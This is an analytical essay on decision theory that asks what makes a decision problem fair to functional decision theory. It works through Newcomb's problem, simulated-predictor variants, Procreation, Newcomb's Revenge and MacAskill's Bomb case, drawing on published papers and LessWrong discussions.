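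The test also avoids a difficulty with the word "depends". Schwarz asks which kind of dependence Yudkowsky and Soares mean, and points out that a causal decision theorist will say the outcome in Newcomb's problem depends on the contents of the box as well as on the agent's behaviour. We can apply the test without settling this, because we only need to check whether agents with the same policy have the same chances. In Newcomb's problem they do, because everyone with the same policy has the same chance of finding a full box.

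The causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that the comparison is fair. Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, makes the disagreement precise using a standard framework taken from James Joyce. A decision problem consists of sets of acts, states and outcomes, and each combination of an act and a state yields exactly one outcome. States describe whatever lies outside the agent's control, and Barnett notes that theories disagree about how far that control extends. For CDT, the full box and the empty box are two states, and a two-boxer who usually faces the empty one has been unlucky. For FDT, which box the agent faces depends largely on her own decision function. Both sides can agree on the table of outcomes and that the problem passes the same-policy test.

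### Earlier ways of classifying problems

Work on forerunners of FDT classified problems by what the outcome depends on. In an "action-determined" problem, the only fact about the agent that affects the outcome is an act she has already performed. In a "decision-determined" problem, the outcome may also depend on which act she is disposed to choose, even before she chooses it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on a choice the agent has not yet made.

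The distinction explains why CDT does well in ordinary life and where its followers start to lose. When every effect of being a certain kind of agent comes after the act and results from it, CDT accounts for all of them. In Newcomb's problem, some of these effects come before the act. A follower of CDT treats the predictor's response as a response to a fixed trait, much as she would treat the effects of a gene, even though the trait is her own tendency to take both boxes.

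The same-policy test is broader than this older classification, which allows an outcome to depend only on decisions the agent actually faces. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who finds box B empty never faces the choice she would have had if it were full. Read strictly, the older definition doesn't cover her case, but the same-policy test does, because a policy includes choices the agent never gets to make.

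Soares and Fallenstein moved further towards treating policies as the basic objects of evaluation. They pointed out that an agent who chooses among policies can always imitate one who observes first and then chooses an act, but the reverse isn't always possible. Choosing a policy can therefore never do worse, if the agent evaluates the policies correctly.

They also describe a procedure for doing so, a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which is closely related to FDT. It represents the environment as a program, E, and the agent as an algorithm, A, that outputs a policy. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each policy, it searches for a mathematical proof that if A outputs that policy, E produces that outcome. It stops at the first proof it finds and returns the policy in that proof.

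In the blackmail example, a researcher can perfectly predict an agent from its source code. He has a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, since an agent that would pay receives the threat. Refusing provably does, because the researcher's model of the agent would also refuse, so he would not release the virus. The procedure therefore recommends refusing.

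Soares and Fallenstein don't define fair problems, and their framework can represent unfair ones. Since E can be any program, it could inspect the agent's source code and pay out only if the code contains the rule for CDT. They acknowledge that the procedure can misidentify the best policy for a given algorithm, even in simple examples. Even where it succeeds, another algorithm with the same policy might do much better or worse. The same-policy test requires showing that every agent with a given policy would do equally well, but finding the best policy for one agent does not.

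### Decision trees

We can describe decision problems in a way that leaves no room for unfairness, instead of testing each one for fairness. One proposal is to use single-player extensive-form games, from game theory. Each game is a tree of possible events. At some points chance picks the next branch with fixed probabilities, and at others the player chooses. Each branch ends in a payoff. Points that the player can't tell apart form an information set, and she must do the same thing at all of them. A policy gives one act for each information set.

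Nothing in such a tree refers to the player's reasoning. The probabilities and payoffs are the same for everyone, so two players with the same policy have the same chances of reaching each end of the tree. Every problem we can represent this way passes the same-policy test. If we also assume that the player knows the tree, her beliefs are accurate. The best policy is the one with the highest average payoff, calculated from the start of the tree.

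It isn't obvious how to represent a predictor in such a tree, because chance moves have fixed probabilities and can't respond to the player's policy. The solution is to make the prediction a move by the player herself. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem looks like this:

1. Chance determines whether the predictor will be right, with probability 99%, or wrong, with probability 1%.
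2. The simulated agent sees two full boxes and takes either box B or both.
3. If the predictor is right, she fills box B only if the simulated agent took box B alone. If she is wrong, she does the opposite.
4. The real agent sees whether box B is full or empty and makes her choice.
5. The branch ends with whatever money is in the boxes that the real agent took.

All the points where the agent sees two full boxes, in the simulation or in reality, belong to one information set. The points where she sees an empty box B form another. An agent who takes only box B when it is full therefore does so in the simulation too. In 99% of cases the predictor fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% she finds it empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This gives the average of $990,010 in the earlier table, and the same method gives the other three figures.

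A follower of CDT or EDT who sees the million wants to know what is best from that point onwards, and taking both boxes is then $1,000 better. To reason like this, she has to be confident that she is the real agent, not the simulated one. Schwarz, replying to the reader who quoted dxu, says he is sure he is the real version of himself. If agents can tell the difference, simulated and real points no longer belong in the same information set, and we have to draw a different tree. In that tree, the best policy is to take only box B in the simulation and both boxes in reality, which earns $991,000 on average. But the simulation would then be useless for predicting the real agent's choice, contrary to the assumption that the predictor is 99% reliable.

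The tree therefore assumes that the simulated and real choices match, without explaining why. In FDT, subjunctive dependence is supposed to explain this. When the predictor runs an exact simulation, it is clear which points to put in the same information set. When she relies on a rough psychological profile, or on how similar people have behaved, whoever draws the tree must first decide how much the prediction depends on the agent's own decision function. The model shows that there is a best policy once this is decided, but not how to decide it.

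Decision trees also omit the resources that reasoning uses. Soares and Fallenstein mention an environment in which an agent might overheat and some acts require more computation than others. Two agents there could have the same policy, yet only the one that calculates for longer might break down. This problem fails the same-policy test even though nobody is punishing an agent for following a particular theory. Decision theorists usually set such problems aside by assuming, as Barnett does explicitly, that the agent has unlimited computing power. But for agents with limited resources, the decision procedure nearly always has some effect of its own, and that assumption can make it seem that only a malicious or contrived predictor could respond to the procedure.

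A tree with a single player also cannot represent other people who make their own choices. The predictor in Newcomb's problem fits easily because she follows a fixed rule. A blackmailer who changes her strategy when she learns how people respond would need to be a second player, and her choices would depend on what she expects of the first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whether FDT evaluates policies or single acts matters only in problems with several agents. The clearest model of fairness therefore leaves out the problems in which their two formulations of the theory might give different results.

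## Problems that strain the definition

A problem can pass the same-policy test, which requires that agents with the same policy face the same chances, and still seem rigged against one theory. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of punishing anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win it.

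### A game that Fiona cannot win

Suppose each player presses a red or a blue button. A copy of Fiona has already faced the same choice, with the same description of the game, and pressed red. Any player who presses red loses $100, and any who presses blue loses nothing. A player's winnings depend only on her act, not on who she is or why she chose it, so the game passes the test.

Fiona computes the same function as her copy on the same input, so she presses red and loses $100. Under FDT, if she imagines her function outputting "blue", she must also imagine the copy pressing blue, so she expects to lose $100 whichever button she considers. She is right, because blue would have been the losing button if FDT had recommended it. Carl only has to work out which button Fiona presses and press the other.

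No theory that always recommends a definite act can recommend the best policy in every problem that passes the test, because someone could build the same game around a copy of one of its followers. Tossing coins would help Fiona here, because if she and her copy toss separate fair coins, everyone, including Fiona, presses the same button as the copy half the time. She then does no worse than Carl.

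Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in an analogous game, where players have to act differently from a copy of Carl. Fiona and Carl each lose the game built around their own copy, so the comparison no longer favours CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to construct such analogues in a principled and general way, or whether one always exists.

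A list of payoffs doesn't show whom a problem is unfair to. In a simpler game, red costs $100 just because the rules say so. The payoffs for each button are the same as before, but Fiona now presses blue and loses nothing. The two games differ only in what would have happened if FDT had recommended blue. To construct an analogue for Carl, someone has to find everything in the problem that depends on FDT and replace it with something that depends on CDT in the same way. This is easy when the rules mention a copy of Fiona, but much harder when FDT affects the problem indirectly, for example through people who once took advice from one of its followers.

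### Simulating a fixed kind of agent

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post by drnickbone, had already raised this difficulty for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In the post's first problem, a truthful predictor offers the usual two boxes and announces that she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and left it empty if the agent took both. Box A contains $1,000 either way. She simulates a TDT agent no matter who is playing.

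FDT gives the same advice as TDT here, so suppose the predictor simulates Fiona. The real Fiona reasons that the simulation computes her own decision function. If that function's output were "take both", box B would be empty and she would get $1,000. If it were "take only box B", she would get $1,000,000. She therefore takes only box B, as the simulated Fiona did. Carl can follow this reasoning and conclude that box B is full, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Even if the predictor puts nearly $1,000,000 in box A, Fiona still leaves it behind, and Carl wins almost twice as much as she does.

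Box B is full for everyone, so players who do the same thing get the same amount, and the problem passes the same-policy test. Fiona and Carl both face a full box, so the problem also meets Wells's stricter requirement of equal options, and Fiona leaves $1,000 behind.

The post contrasts this with a plainly unfair problem in which the predictor leaves box B empty whenever she detects that the player follows TDT. This problem is much like the scan that punishes followers of CDT.

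Another problem in the post prevents players from escaping by choosing at random. The predictor offers ten boxes, and the player may take only one. The predictor has run repeated simulations to find the box that a follower of TDT is least likely to take, and has put $1,000,000 in it. If several boxes tie, the million goes in the one with the lowest number. Fiona, again standing in for the follower of TDT, wins only if she takes the box she is least likely to take. The probability of that can't exceed 1/10, because her probabilities for the ten boxes add up to 1. She does best by choosing every box with equal probability. The predictor then puts the million in box 1. Anyone else can work out that it is there, so Carl wins for certain, while Fiona wins 10% of the time. With more boxes, her chance is even smaller.

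### Whether these problems are fair

The readers who replied to drnickbone disagreed about this. One called the first problem discrimination in disguise, since the predictor fills box B for everyone except TDT followers, for whom the contents depend on their choice. To illustrate, the reader imagined TDT-prime, a theory that differs from TDT only in an irrelevant way that keeps its followers from counting as duplicates of the simulated agent. A follower of TDT-prime would take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky's standard of fairness depends only on what agents do and what others predict they will do. The problem meets that standard, even though it "acts like an unfair test".

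A third reader argued more specifically that everyone except the TDT follower knows they are not the simulated agent, and that she lacks this information because of her theory, whatever she decides. This explains why Fiona can't simply copy Carl. If she knew she was the real player, her decision function would receive a different input from the simulation's, and she could safely take both boxes.

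Some readers proposed telling the agent which program the predictor had simulated. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a source code comment that doesn't affect how they run. If the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice, Bob can see that he is not the simulated program and take both boxes. One participant worried that programs that distinguish themselves in this way would stop cooperating with near copies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The reader who had proposed Alice and Bob replied that they could still cooperate because their situations would be symmetrical. But the participant who raised the worry also pointed out that every variant would have its own version of the problem, so Bob would still be caught when the predictor simulates Bob.

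The post also discusses whether a TDT follower who expected such problems would want to turn herself into a follower of CDT. That would be embarrassing for TDT, which was supposed to make such changes unnecessary. The change would help only if the simulated agent could not make it too. If the simulated agent also became a CDT follower, it would take both boxes, and the real player would find box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable", meaning that its followers would not want to replace it, but they limit this claim to fair problems.

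Applying their footnote's proposal to the first problem reverses the result. When the predictor simulates Carl, the simulated Carl takes both boxes, so box B is empty and the real Carl gets $1,000. When the predictor simulates Fiona, the real Fiona gets $1,000,000. Comparing each player's result in their own version puts Fiona $999,000 ahead instead of $1,000 behind. But together, the two versions are Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so a two-boxer has the same reasons as before to reject the comparison.

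One reader described a version that treats the two theories evenly without that adjustment. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a follower of CDT on heads and a follower of TDT on tails. Box B is full only if the simulated agent took box B alone. If Fiona again replaces the TDT follower, the simulated Carl takes both boxes and the simulated Fiona takes only box B, so box B is full half the time for every player. The real Fiona takes only box B and wins $500,000 on average, while the real Carl takes both and wins $501,000. The reader gave Carl's average as $500,500, but Carl gets the $1,000 in box A however the coin lands. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, Fiona would get only $1,000.

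Another reader said that CDT's recommendation is still a stupid mistake here, just a less costly one. Carl benefits from what Fiona would do, and she suffers from what he would do. Each theory's recommendation affects the followers of both, but only Carl gets the extra $1,000.

A case from everyday life has the same structure as drnickbone's first problem. A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested it in 2020, and Schwarz restated it more clearly. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that before paying she had worked out what FDT would recommend if she later asked for the $9. FDT recommended returning it, which amused her so much that she gave him $20. If it had recommended keeping the $9, she would have given him $10.

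If Fred follows FDT, he compares keeping $10 with receiving $20 and returning $9, so he returns the $9 and ends up with $11. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. The reader pointed out that Alice's payment doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows, so the case is fair "by any normal definition". The case would favour FDT if Alice had predicted what Fred himself would do instead of working out what FDT recommends. Fred would then have received only $10 if he followed CDT, but would still have ended up with $11 if he followed FDT.

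### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation, the agent's father takes the place of the simulation. The agent is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather live miserably than never have existed.

Schwarz gives no numbers, so we add some for illustration. Let a happy life be worth 100, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Otherwise, he had children for unrelated reasons.

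CDT recommends having no children. The agent already exists, and nothing she does now can change that, so she compares a happy life without children, worth 100, with a miserable life with them, worth 60.

According to FDT, she should consider what her father would have done if the theory had recommended something else. If it recommended having no children, there is a 50% chance that he would have had none and she would never have existed, so that recommendation is worth 50 on average. If it recommended having children, she would exist for certain and be miserable, which is worth 60. FDT therefore recommends having children, and with these values it does so whenever the chance that her father was in the same position is above 40%.

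A follower of FDT gets 60 and a follower of CDT gets 100, so Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life. This comparison requires the father's theory to stay the same whichever theory the child follows. Every child then exists, whatever she decides, and gets 60 if she has children and 100 if she doesn't. This version of the problem passes the same-policy test, and FDT agents do worse in it than CDT agents.

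The result changes if father and child always follow the same theory. A CDT-following father who faced the choice would have had no children. A follower of CDT therefore has a 50% chance of never existing and a 50% chance of a happy life, for an average of 50, while a follower of FDT always exists and gets 60. FDT wins this comparison, which is the one to make under the footnote's proposal. Yet every follower of CDT who exists is happier than every follower of FDT, so a survey of living people would favour CDT. FDT does better only if we count the people who were never born as having lost something.

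In 2022 a reader objected to Schwarz's comparison on similar grounds. The reader argued that having no children leads to a good life for a follower of CDT but to no life at all for a follower of FDT, so the two don't face the same problem. A causal decision theorist would reply that both are already alive, so having no children would give either of them a good life. Schwarz saw no "meaningful statistical sense" in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. Such a sense exists if father and child follow the same theory, but Schwarz's description doesn't say that they do.

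Other readers doubted that the situation is possible. If FDT gives the agent a reason to have children only because her father faced the same choice, her father needed the same reason, and so did his father. The first ancestor in this line would have lacked that reason, so FDT would have recommended that he have no children. Schwarz replied that the agent isn't certain her father faced the same choice and only has reason to believe he did.

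This reply seems right, as long as enough people have children for unrelated reasons. Their children can then have the same evidence about their fathers as everyone else, and a new line of FDT followers can begin with one of them. But the problem is fair only if the agent's beliefs are also accurate. If FDT followers who faced this choice never had children, she could be sure that her father wasn't one of them, and under FDT she should have no children.

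### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz later added a note to his post about a case he thought "even more obvious", which he calls Newcomb's Revenge in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A demon has tried to work out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is empty if the demon concluded that she would take only one box there, and contains $1,000,000 if the demon concluded that she would take both.

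Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, including followers of FDT. If the demon makes no mistakes, anyone who would take one box in the original problem gets $1,000 and anyone who would take both gets $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call the Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem. In each case a demon gives the million to people with a particular disposition, and to him the cases look "completely analogous".

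The Revenge isn't fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Fiona and Carl do the same thing in it and get different amounts, so it fails the same-policy test. It resembles the case of the mind reader, which Yudkowsky and Soares exclude because she rewards people for what they would do in another problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can get the million by being disposed to take one box in that same problem, but no disposition about the Revenge itself would fill its opaque box. Schwarz's analogy still challenges anyone who defends one-boxing as a good disposition to have in general, since agents with that disposition get less in the Revenge.

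How good the disposition is then depends on how often each problem occurs. With perfect predictors, one-boxers get $999,000 more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in the Revenge, so they do better overall only if they face Newcomb's problem at least slightly more often. A reader argued that Newcomb's problem is the more common one, because people constantly decide whether to trust us by judging our character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that this may depend on assuming that people care only about things like money, when they also care about integrity, other people and their own reputation.

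FDT doesn't always require one-boxing either. As with the mind reader, Fiona takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she thinks it likely enough that a demon is also using her choice there to fill a box in the Revenge. The Revenge therefore hurts her mainly when she doesn't expect it.

### Whether any case could refute the claim

Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. If passing the same-policy test were enough to make a problem fair, their footnote would refute the general claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They need a stricter definition of fairness, and the problems that drnickbone and Schwarz describe suggest one.

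Let v(A, π) be the average winnings of an agent who uses procedure A, supposing that A recommended policy π and that everything depending on this recommendation changed with it. A problem is fair in the stricter sense if the same policy would win the same amount on average whichever procedure recommended it, so that v(A, π) = v(A′, π) for all A, A′ and π. The table gives v for four problems, with Fiona in place of any simulated follower of TDT.

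| Problem | If her theory recommended | FDT follower gets | CDT follower gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Taking only box B | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Taking both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Predictor simulates Fiona | Taking only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor simulates Fiona | Taking both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Coin decides whom to simulate | Taking only box B | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
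| Coin decides whom to simulate | Taking both | $1,000 | $501,000 |
| Procreation, father's theory fixed | Having children | 60 | 60 |
| Procreation, father's theory fixed | Having none | 50 | 100 |

Only Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. The definition also excludes the game built around Carl's copy, so it doesn't only protect FDT. But FDT can't lose in any problem that meets the definition. An FDT follower who correctly judges what depends on her theory's recommendation chooses the policy with the highest value, and that policy is worth no more to anyone else. The claim is then true by definition, so no case could refute it.

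A causal decision theorist would fill in the table differently, because she would hold the contents of the boxes fixed when she imagines a different act. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT usually has an empty box B and would get nothing by taking it alone, while a follower of FDT would usually get $1,000,000 by the same act, so the problem counts as unfair. When the predictor simulates Fiona, both players have a full box B and would get the same amount for the same act, so the problem counts as fair. In that problem, the follower of FDT gets $1,000 less than the follower of CDT. Schwarz sees a reading of the definition on which FDT does better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT".

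Intuition could be an independent check on the definition if people judged whether a problem was fair before working out which theory loses. The coin-toss version is probably the best candidate for a counterexample based on such judgments. The predictor is equally likely to simulate a follower of either theory and pays every player by the same rule, yet Fiona ends up with $1,000 less than Carl.

A defender of FDT could answer that Fiona has done as well as she can. Followers of either theory get $499,000 more if their theory recommends taking only box B than if it recommends taking both, and only FDT recommends taking only box B. The reader who described this version under *Problematic Problems for TDT* said that the best one agent can do isn't always the best anyone can do. This is a reasonable defence of Fiona's choice, but it replaces the claim that FDT's followers do at least as well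 as everyone else with the weaker claim that they get as much as FDT could have got them.

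## Whether the predictor's error makes the bomb case unfair

The predictor in Bomb simulates whoever is playing, whereas in most of the problems where Fiona does badly, the predictor simulates a follower of FDT no matter who is playing. Still, some readers have concluded that Bomb is unfair, because an agent who follows FDT can burn to death in it, but only because the predictor made a mistake. We can check this by working out how agents with different policies do in the whole setup, starting before the prediction.

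### What each policy loses

Assume again that the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note. Any sensible agent who finds Left empty will take it, since it is free, so we only need to compare policies that differ in what she would do if she saw a bomb. Let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the dollar loss that the agent would consider as bad as burning to death.

- An agent who would take Left usually finds it empty and loses nothing. With probability ε the predictor errs and she loses D, so her average loss is εD.
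- An agent who would take Right usually finds a bomb in Left and pays $100. With probability ε she finds Left empty and pays nothing, so her average loss is (1 − ε) × $100, or just under $100.

Left is therefore the better policy as long as D is less than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. We get the same figure if we imagine a trillion trillion agents with each policy. Of those who would take Left, about one burns to death and the rest pay nothing. Those who would take Right all survive, but they pay about $10²⁶ in total. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000 in their examples. On that valuation, an agent who would take Left loses 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average.

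FDT would recommend Right to someone who set D above 10²⁶, or who refused to accept any chance of death in return for money, because an FDT agent maximises whatever she values. But few people value their lives this way. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater chance of dying than one in a trillion trillion.

A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suspected that these extreme numbers distort people's judgment. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor errs 5% of the time, an agent who would take Left loses $50 on average and an agent who would take Right loses $95. FDT still recommends Left, so one in 20 agents who follow it sees the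 fine and pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. This is less horrible than burning to death but still looks like a mistake, so the extreme numbers can't be the only reason people object to FDT's advice.

### Errors that could happen to anyone

Bomb passes the same-policy test. Suppose Fiona and a man who always takes Left out of superstition both play the game. The predictor simulates each of them, sees the simulation take Left, and leaves that box empty unless she errs. Both players face the same 10⁻²⁴ chance of a bomb, and either would burn if there were one. Two people who would take Right also have the same chances as each other, whatever their reasons.

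The bomb case also meets the stricter definition of fairness suggested by the problems with a simulated Fiona. Under that definition, a policy must earn the same on average whichever theory recommends it. If CDT recommended Left, its followers would lose εD on average, just as followers of FDT do. The agent's beliefs are also accurate, since she knows how often the predictor errs and knows from the note what it did.

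One argument that the case is unfair appears in a comment on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT posted on LessWrong in August 2025. The commenter argued that if the note is always true, the bomb is there regardless of the agent's decision function. The commenter later decided that this was only part of the answer, and added that Bomb is unfair because the situation MacAskill describes occurs in almost none of the agent's possible futures.

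The argument about dependence wrongly infers, from the note's correctly reporting where the bomb is, that the bomb would have been there whatever the agent was going to do. If the predictor had put a bomb in Left for everyone, FDT would recommend Right, as CDT does, and MacAskill would have no objection. Bomb is a problem for FDT only because whether there is a bomb in Left normally depends on the agent's decision function.

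This dependence may remain even when the predictor errs. Suppose the simulated agent takes Left but the predictor misreads the result as Right. If the agent's decision function had output "Right", the same misreading would have meant no bomb in the box. The bomb's placement still depends on her output, but in the reverse of the way the predictor intended. Alternatively, a faulty machine might have put a bomb in Left regardless of the simulation, so that its placement didn't depend on her output. MacAskill doesn't explain how the error happened, but this makes no difference to fairness, because each kind of accident is as likely to happen to one agent as to any other with the same policy.

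The rarity of the situation doesn't make it unfair either. Newcomb's problem passes the same-policy test even though 1% of one-boxers leave with nothing, because every one-boxer runs the same risk. If a 1% chance of bad luck is acceptable, a much smaller chance should be too. Defenders of FDT also need errors to be rare, since otherwise Left would not be the better policy.

We can make the case unfair by changing whom the errors affect. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 1% of FDT followers but still wrong about only one in a trillion trillion other people. If Fiona's policy were to take Left, as the superstitious man's is, she would be far more likely than him to find a bomb. If death is counted as a $1,000,000 loss, this policy would cost her $10,000 on average. Under FDT, she should therefore take Right if she knows about the predictor's bias. She then loses $99 on average, while the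 superstitious man loses almost nothing. Fiona has done as well as she could, and she does worse than him only because the predictor is less accurate about people like her.

MacAskill gives a single error rate for the predictor, but its reliability could still differ between people in this way. If only one person in a billion would take Left on seeing a bomb, and the predictor made errors only about those people, it could be wrong about them once in 10¹⁵ cases and still have an overall error rate of 10⁻²⁴. The case would still be fair if this higher rate applied to everyone who would take Left, but not if it applied only to followers of FDT. Since MacAskill doesn't mention any such difference, the natural reading is that the predictor is equally reliable about everyone.

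### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason not to dismiss Bomb because of the predictor's error, since they accept the same kind of error in Mechanical Blackmail, their own problem described earlier. The program publishes a secret that would cost the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 each, so the blackmailer starts it only if she expects the agent to pay the $1,000.

Let ε now be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. An agent who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse receives it only when the blackmailer errs, so she loses ε × $1,000,000 on average. The losses are equal when ε is 0.1%, so FDT recommends refusing below that rate and paying above it.

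In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Fiona refuses to pay because the error rate is 0.09%. They then give a rate at which she would pay, which one copy of the paper prints as 0.011%. That can't be right, because refusing at that rate would cost only $110 on average, less than in the first example. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

If the letter comes anyway, Fiona refuses and loses $1,000,000 because of a policy that saves her $100 on average. An agent who takes Left in Bomb also saves about $100 on average and suffers a terrible loss when the predictor errs. The table compares these two cases and the version of Bomb with a fine.

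| Problem | Cost of giving in | Loss if she doesn't | Error rate | FDT recommends giving in above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Bomb with a fine | $100 | $1,000 | 5% | about 9% |
| Bomb, with death at $1,000,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | about 0.01% |

Refusing to pay is a much closer decision for Fiona than taking Left is in Bomb. If the blackmailer were slightly less reliable, paying would be the better policy, whereas the predictor in Bomb would have to err about 10²⁰ times as often before FDT recommended Right.

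One difference between the cases might affect our intuitions. The blackmailer wants money, so people who refuse to pay give her less reason to threaten them, and refusing can look like standing up to a bully. The predictor in Bomb wants nothing from the agent. But this difference plays no part in FDT's calculation, which uses only the losses and their probabilities under each policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that Fiona should choose this way even if it means doing badly in the world she observes. They present her refusal as a success for FDT, so they can't consistently call Bomb unfair on the grounds that its predictor made a mistake.

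### Whether Bomb punishes followers of FDT

The LessWrong user Heighn doesn't dismiss the case either. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn agrees that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is right, because people who would take Left almost never face the bomb. In support, Heighn quotes Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Vaniver compared MacAskill's criticism to calling airline passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew when they boarded. The comparison supports Left as a policy to have before the prediction, but it doesn't settle what to do after seeing the bomb, because passengers can't see the crash before they board.

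Heighn also answers MacAskill's remark that nobody should want to follow FDT in a world where FDT's followers are burned at the stake. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Heighn thinks we can learn nothing from such worlds about which theory is best. A reader who replied to the post took a similar view of Bomb, saying that people can construct such dilemmas against every decision theory. This reader wanted to know how FDT does across a broad class of fair problems, and thought one bad result mattered little.

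Said Achmiz, the most persistent critic of FDT in the discussion, rejected the comparison. He replied that in Bomb the agent is free to take Right and live, but following FDT means killing herself. The reader answered that the case seemed unfair because it depends on an extremely unlikely event. Achmiz didn't see why that would make it unfair. A defender of FDT agreed, since the situation is the same for every theory, but still disagreed with Achmiz about which box to take.

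Achmiz is right to distinguish Bomb from a punishment for following FDT. If a tyrant burns Fiona because of her theory, she dies whichever box she takes. In Bomb, anyone who takes Left when it contains the bomb dies, including the superstitious man, and anyone who takes Right lives. FDT's followers die there only because FDT recommends Left, so they can't call the problem unfair.

Another reader offered a case with a similar gamble but no error. A borrower needs a $1,000 loan and must repay $1,100 a year later, when the lender, Bob, will have no way to collect it. Bob's psychologists can predict very reliably what the borrower will do. Bob will lend only to someone who would repay him even in the very unlikely event that they needed the $1,100 to save their own life. The reader thought being that kind of person would be an advantage.

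Achmiz disagreed, and added that the case lacked the predictor's mistake, which he considered the crucial element in Bomb. But the borrower might die even though the psychologists predicted him correctly, and Achmiz still saw no advantage in being someone who would repay. So the mistake can't be his only objection to Bomb. He thinks an agent shouldn't choose certain death when she could live, however she came to face that choice.

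### What the simulated agent saw

So far we have assumed that the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, but MacAskill doesn't say so. The predictor might instead have shown the simulated agent an empty Left box. FDT gives different advice in the two cases, even though both pass the same-policy test. The table shows the rounded average losses of all four policies, counting death as a $1,000,000 loss.

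| If she sees a bomb | If Left is empty | Loss if the simulation saw a bomb | Loss if the simulation saw an empty box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻¹⁸ |
| Right | Left | $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Left | Right | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

A commenter on MacAskill's post raised the possibility that the simulated agent saw an empty box. In that case, a bomb means that the predictor erred, and what the real agent would do on seeing the bomb doesn't affect whether it is there. Followers of all three theories then take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb, so none of them burns.

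On this reading, the predictor's mistakes may not show up in her record. Suppose she mistakenly predicts Right and puts a bomb in Left. The agent sees the bomb and takes Right, so the prediction comes true. A predictor who skipped the simulation, put a bomb in Left for everyone and always predicted Right would never be wrong about anyone who avoids bombs. To measure the predictor's reliability, we would have to compare her predictions with what the simulated agents did, not with what the real agents did afterwards.

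If the simulated agent saw a bomb, FDT's original argument for Left applies, and the best policy is to take Left whatever the real agent sees. Another commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* drew the same distinction. If the predictor simulated how the agent would respond to a prediction of Right, this commenter would take Left, reasoning that the agent is then almost certainly the simulation. If there was no simulation and the agent knows the prediction was Right, the commenter thought she should take Right. The commenter compared her to someone who wakes up in Parfit's desert after the driver has decided to rescue him and must then decide whether to pay.

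MacAskill must mean that the simulated agent saw a bomb. He says that if the agent's algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, which follows only if both received the same input. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* reads the case the same way. It argues that the simulated agent must see everything relevant that the real one sees, since any difference could lead them to choose differently and break the subjunctive dependence. It also denies that the agent who takes Left knows she will burn, since for all she knows she is the simulation.

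One commenter replied that the predictor could study the agent's brain instead of running a simulation. The agent would then have no particular reason to suspect that she was simulated, but FDT would apparently still recommend Left. This seems right, as long as the predictor works out what the agent's decision function would do on seeing the bomb. The average losses depend on how reliable the prediction is, whether or not a simulated agent ever existed.

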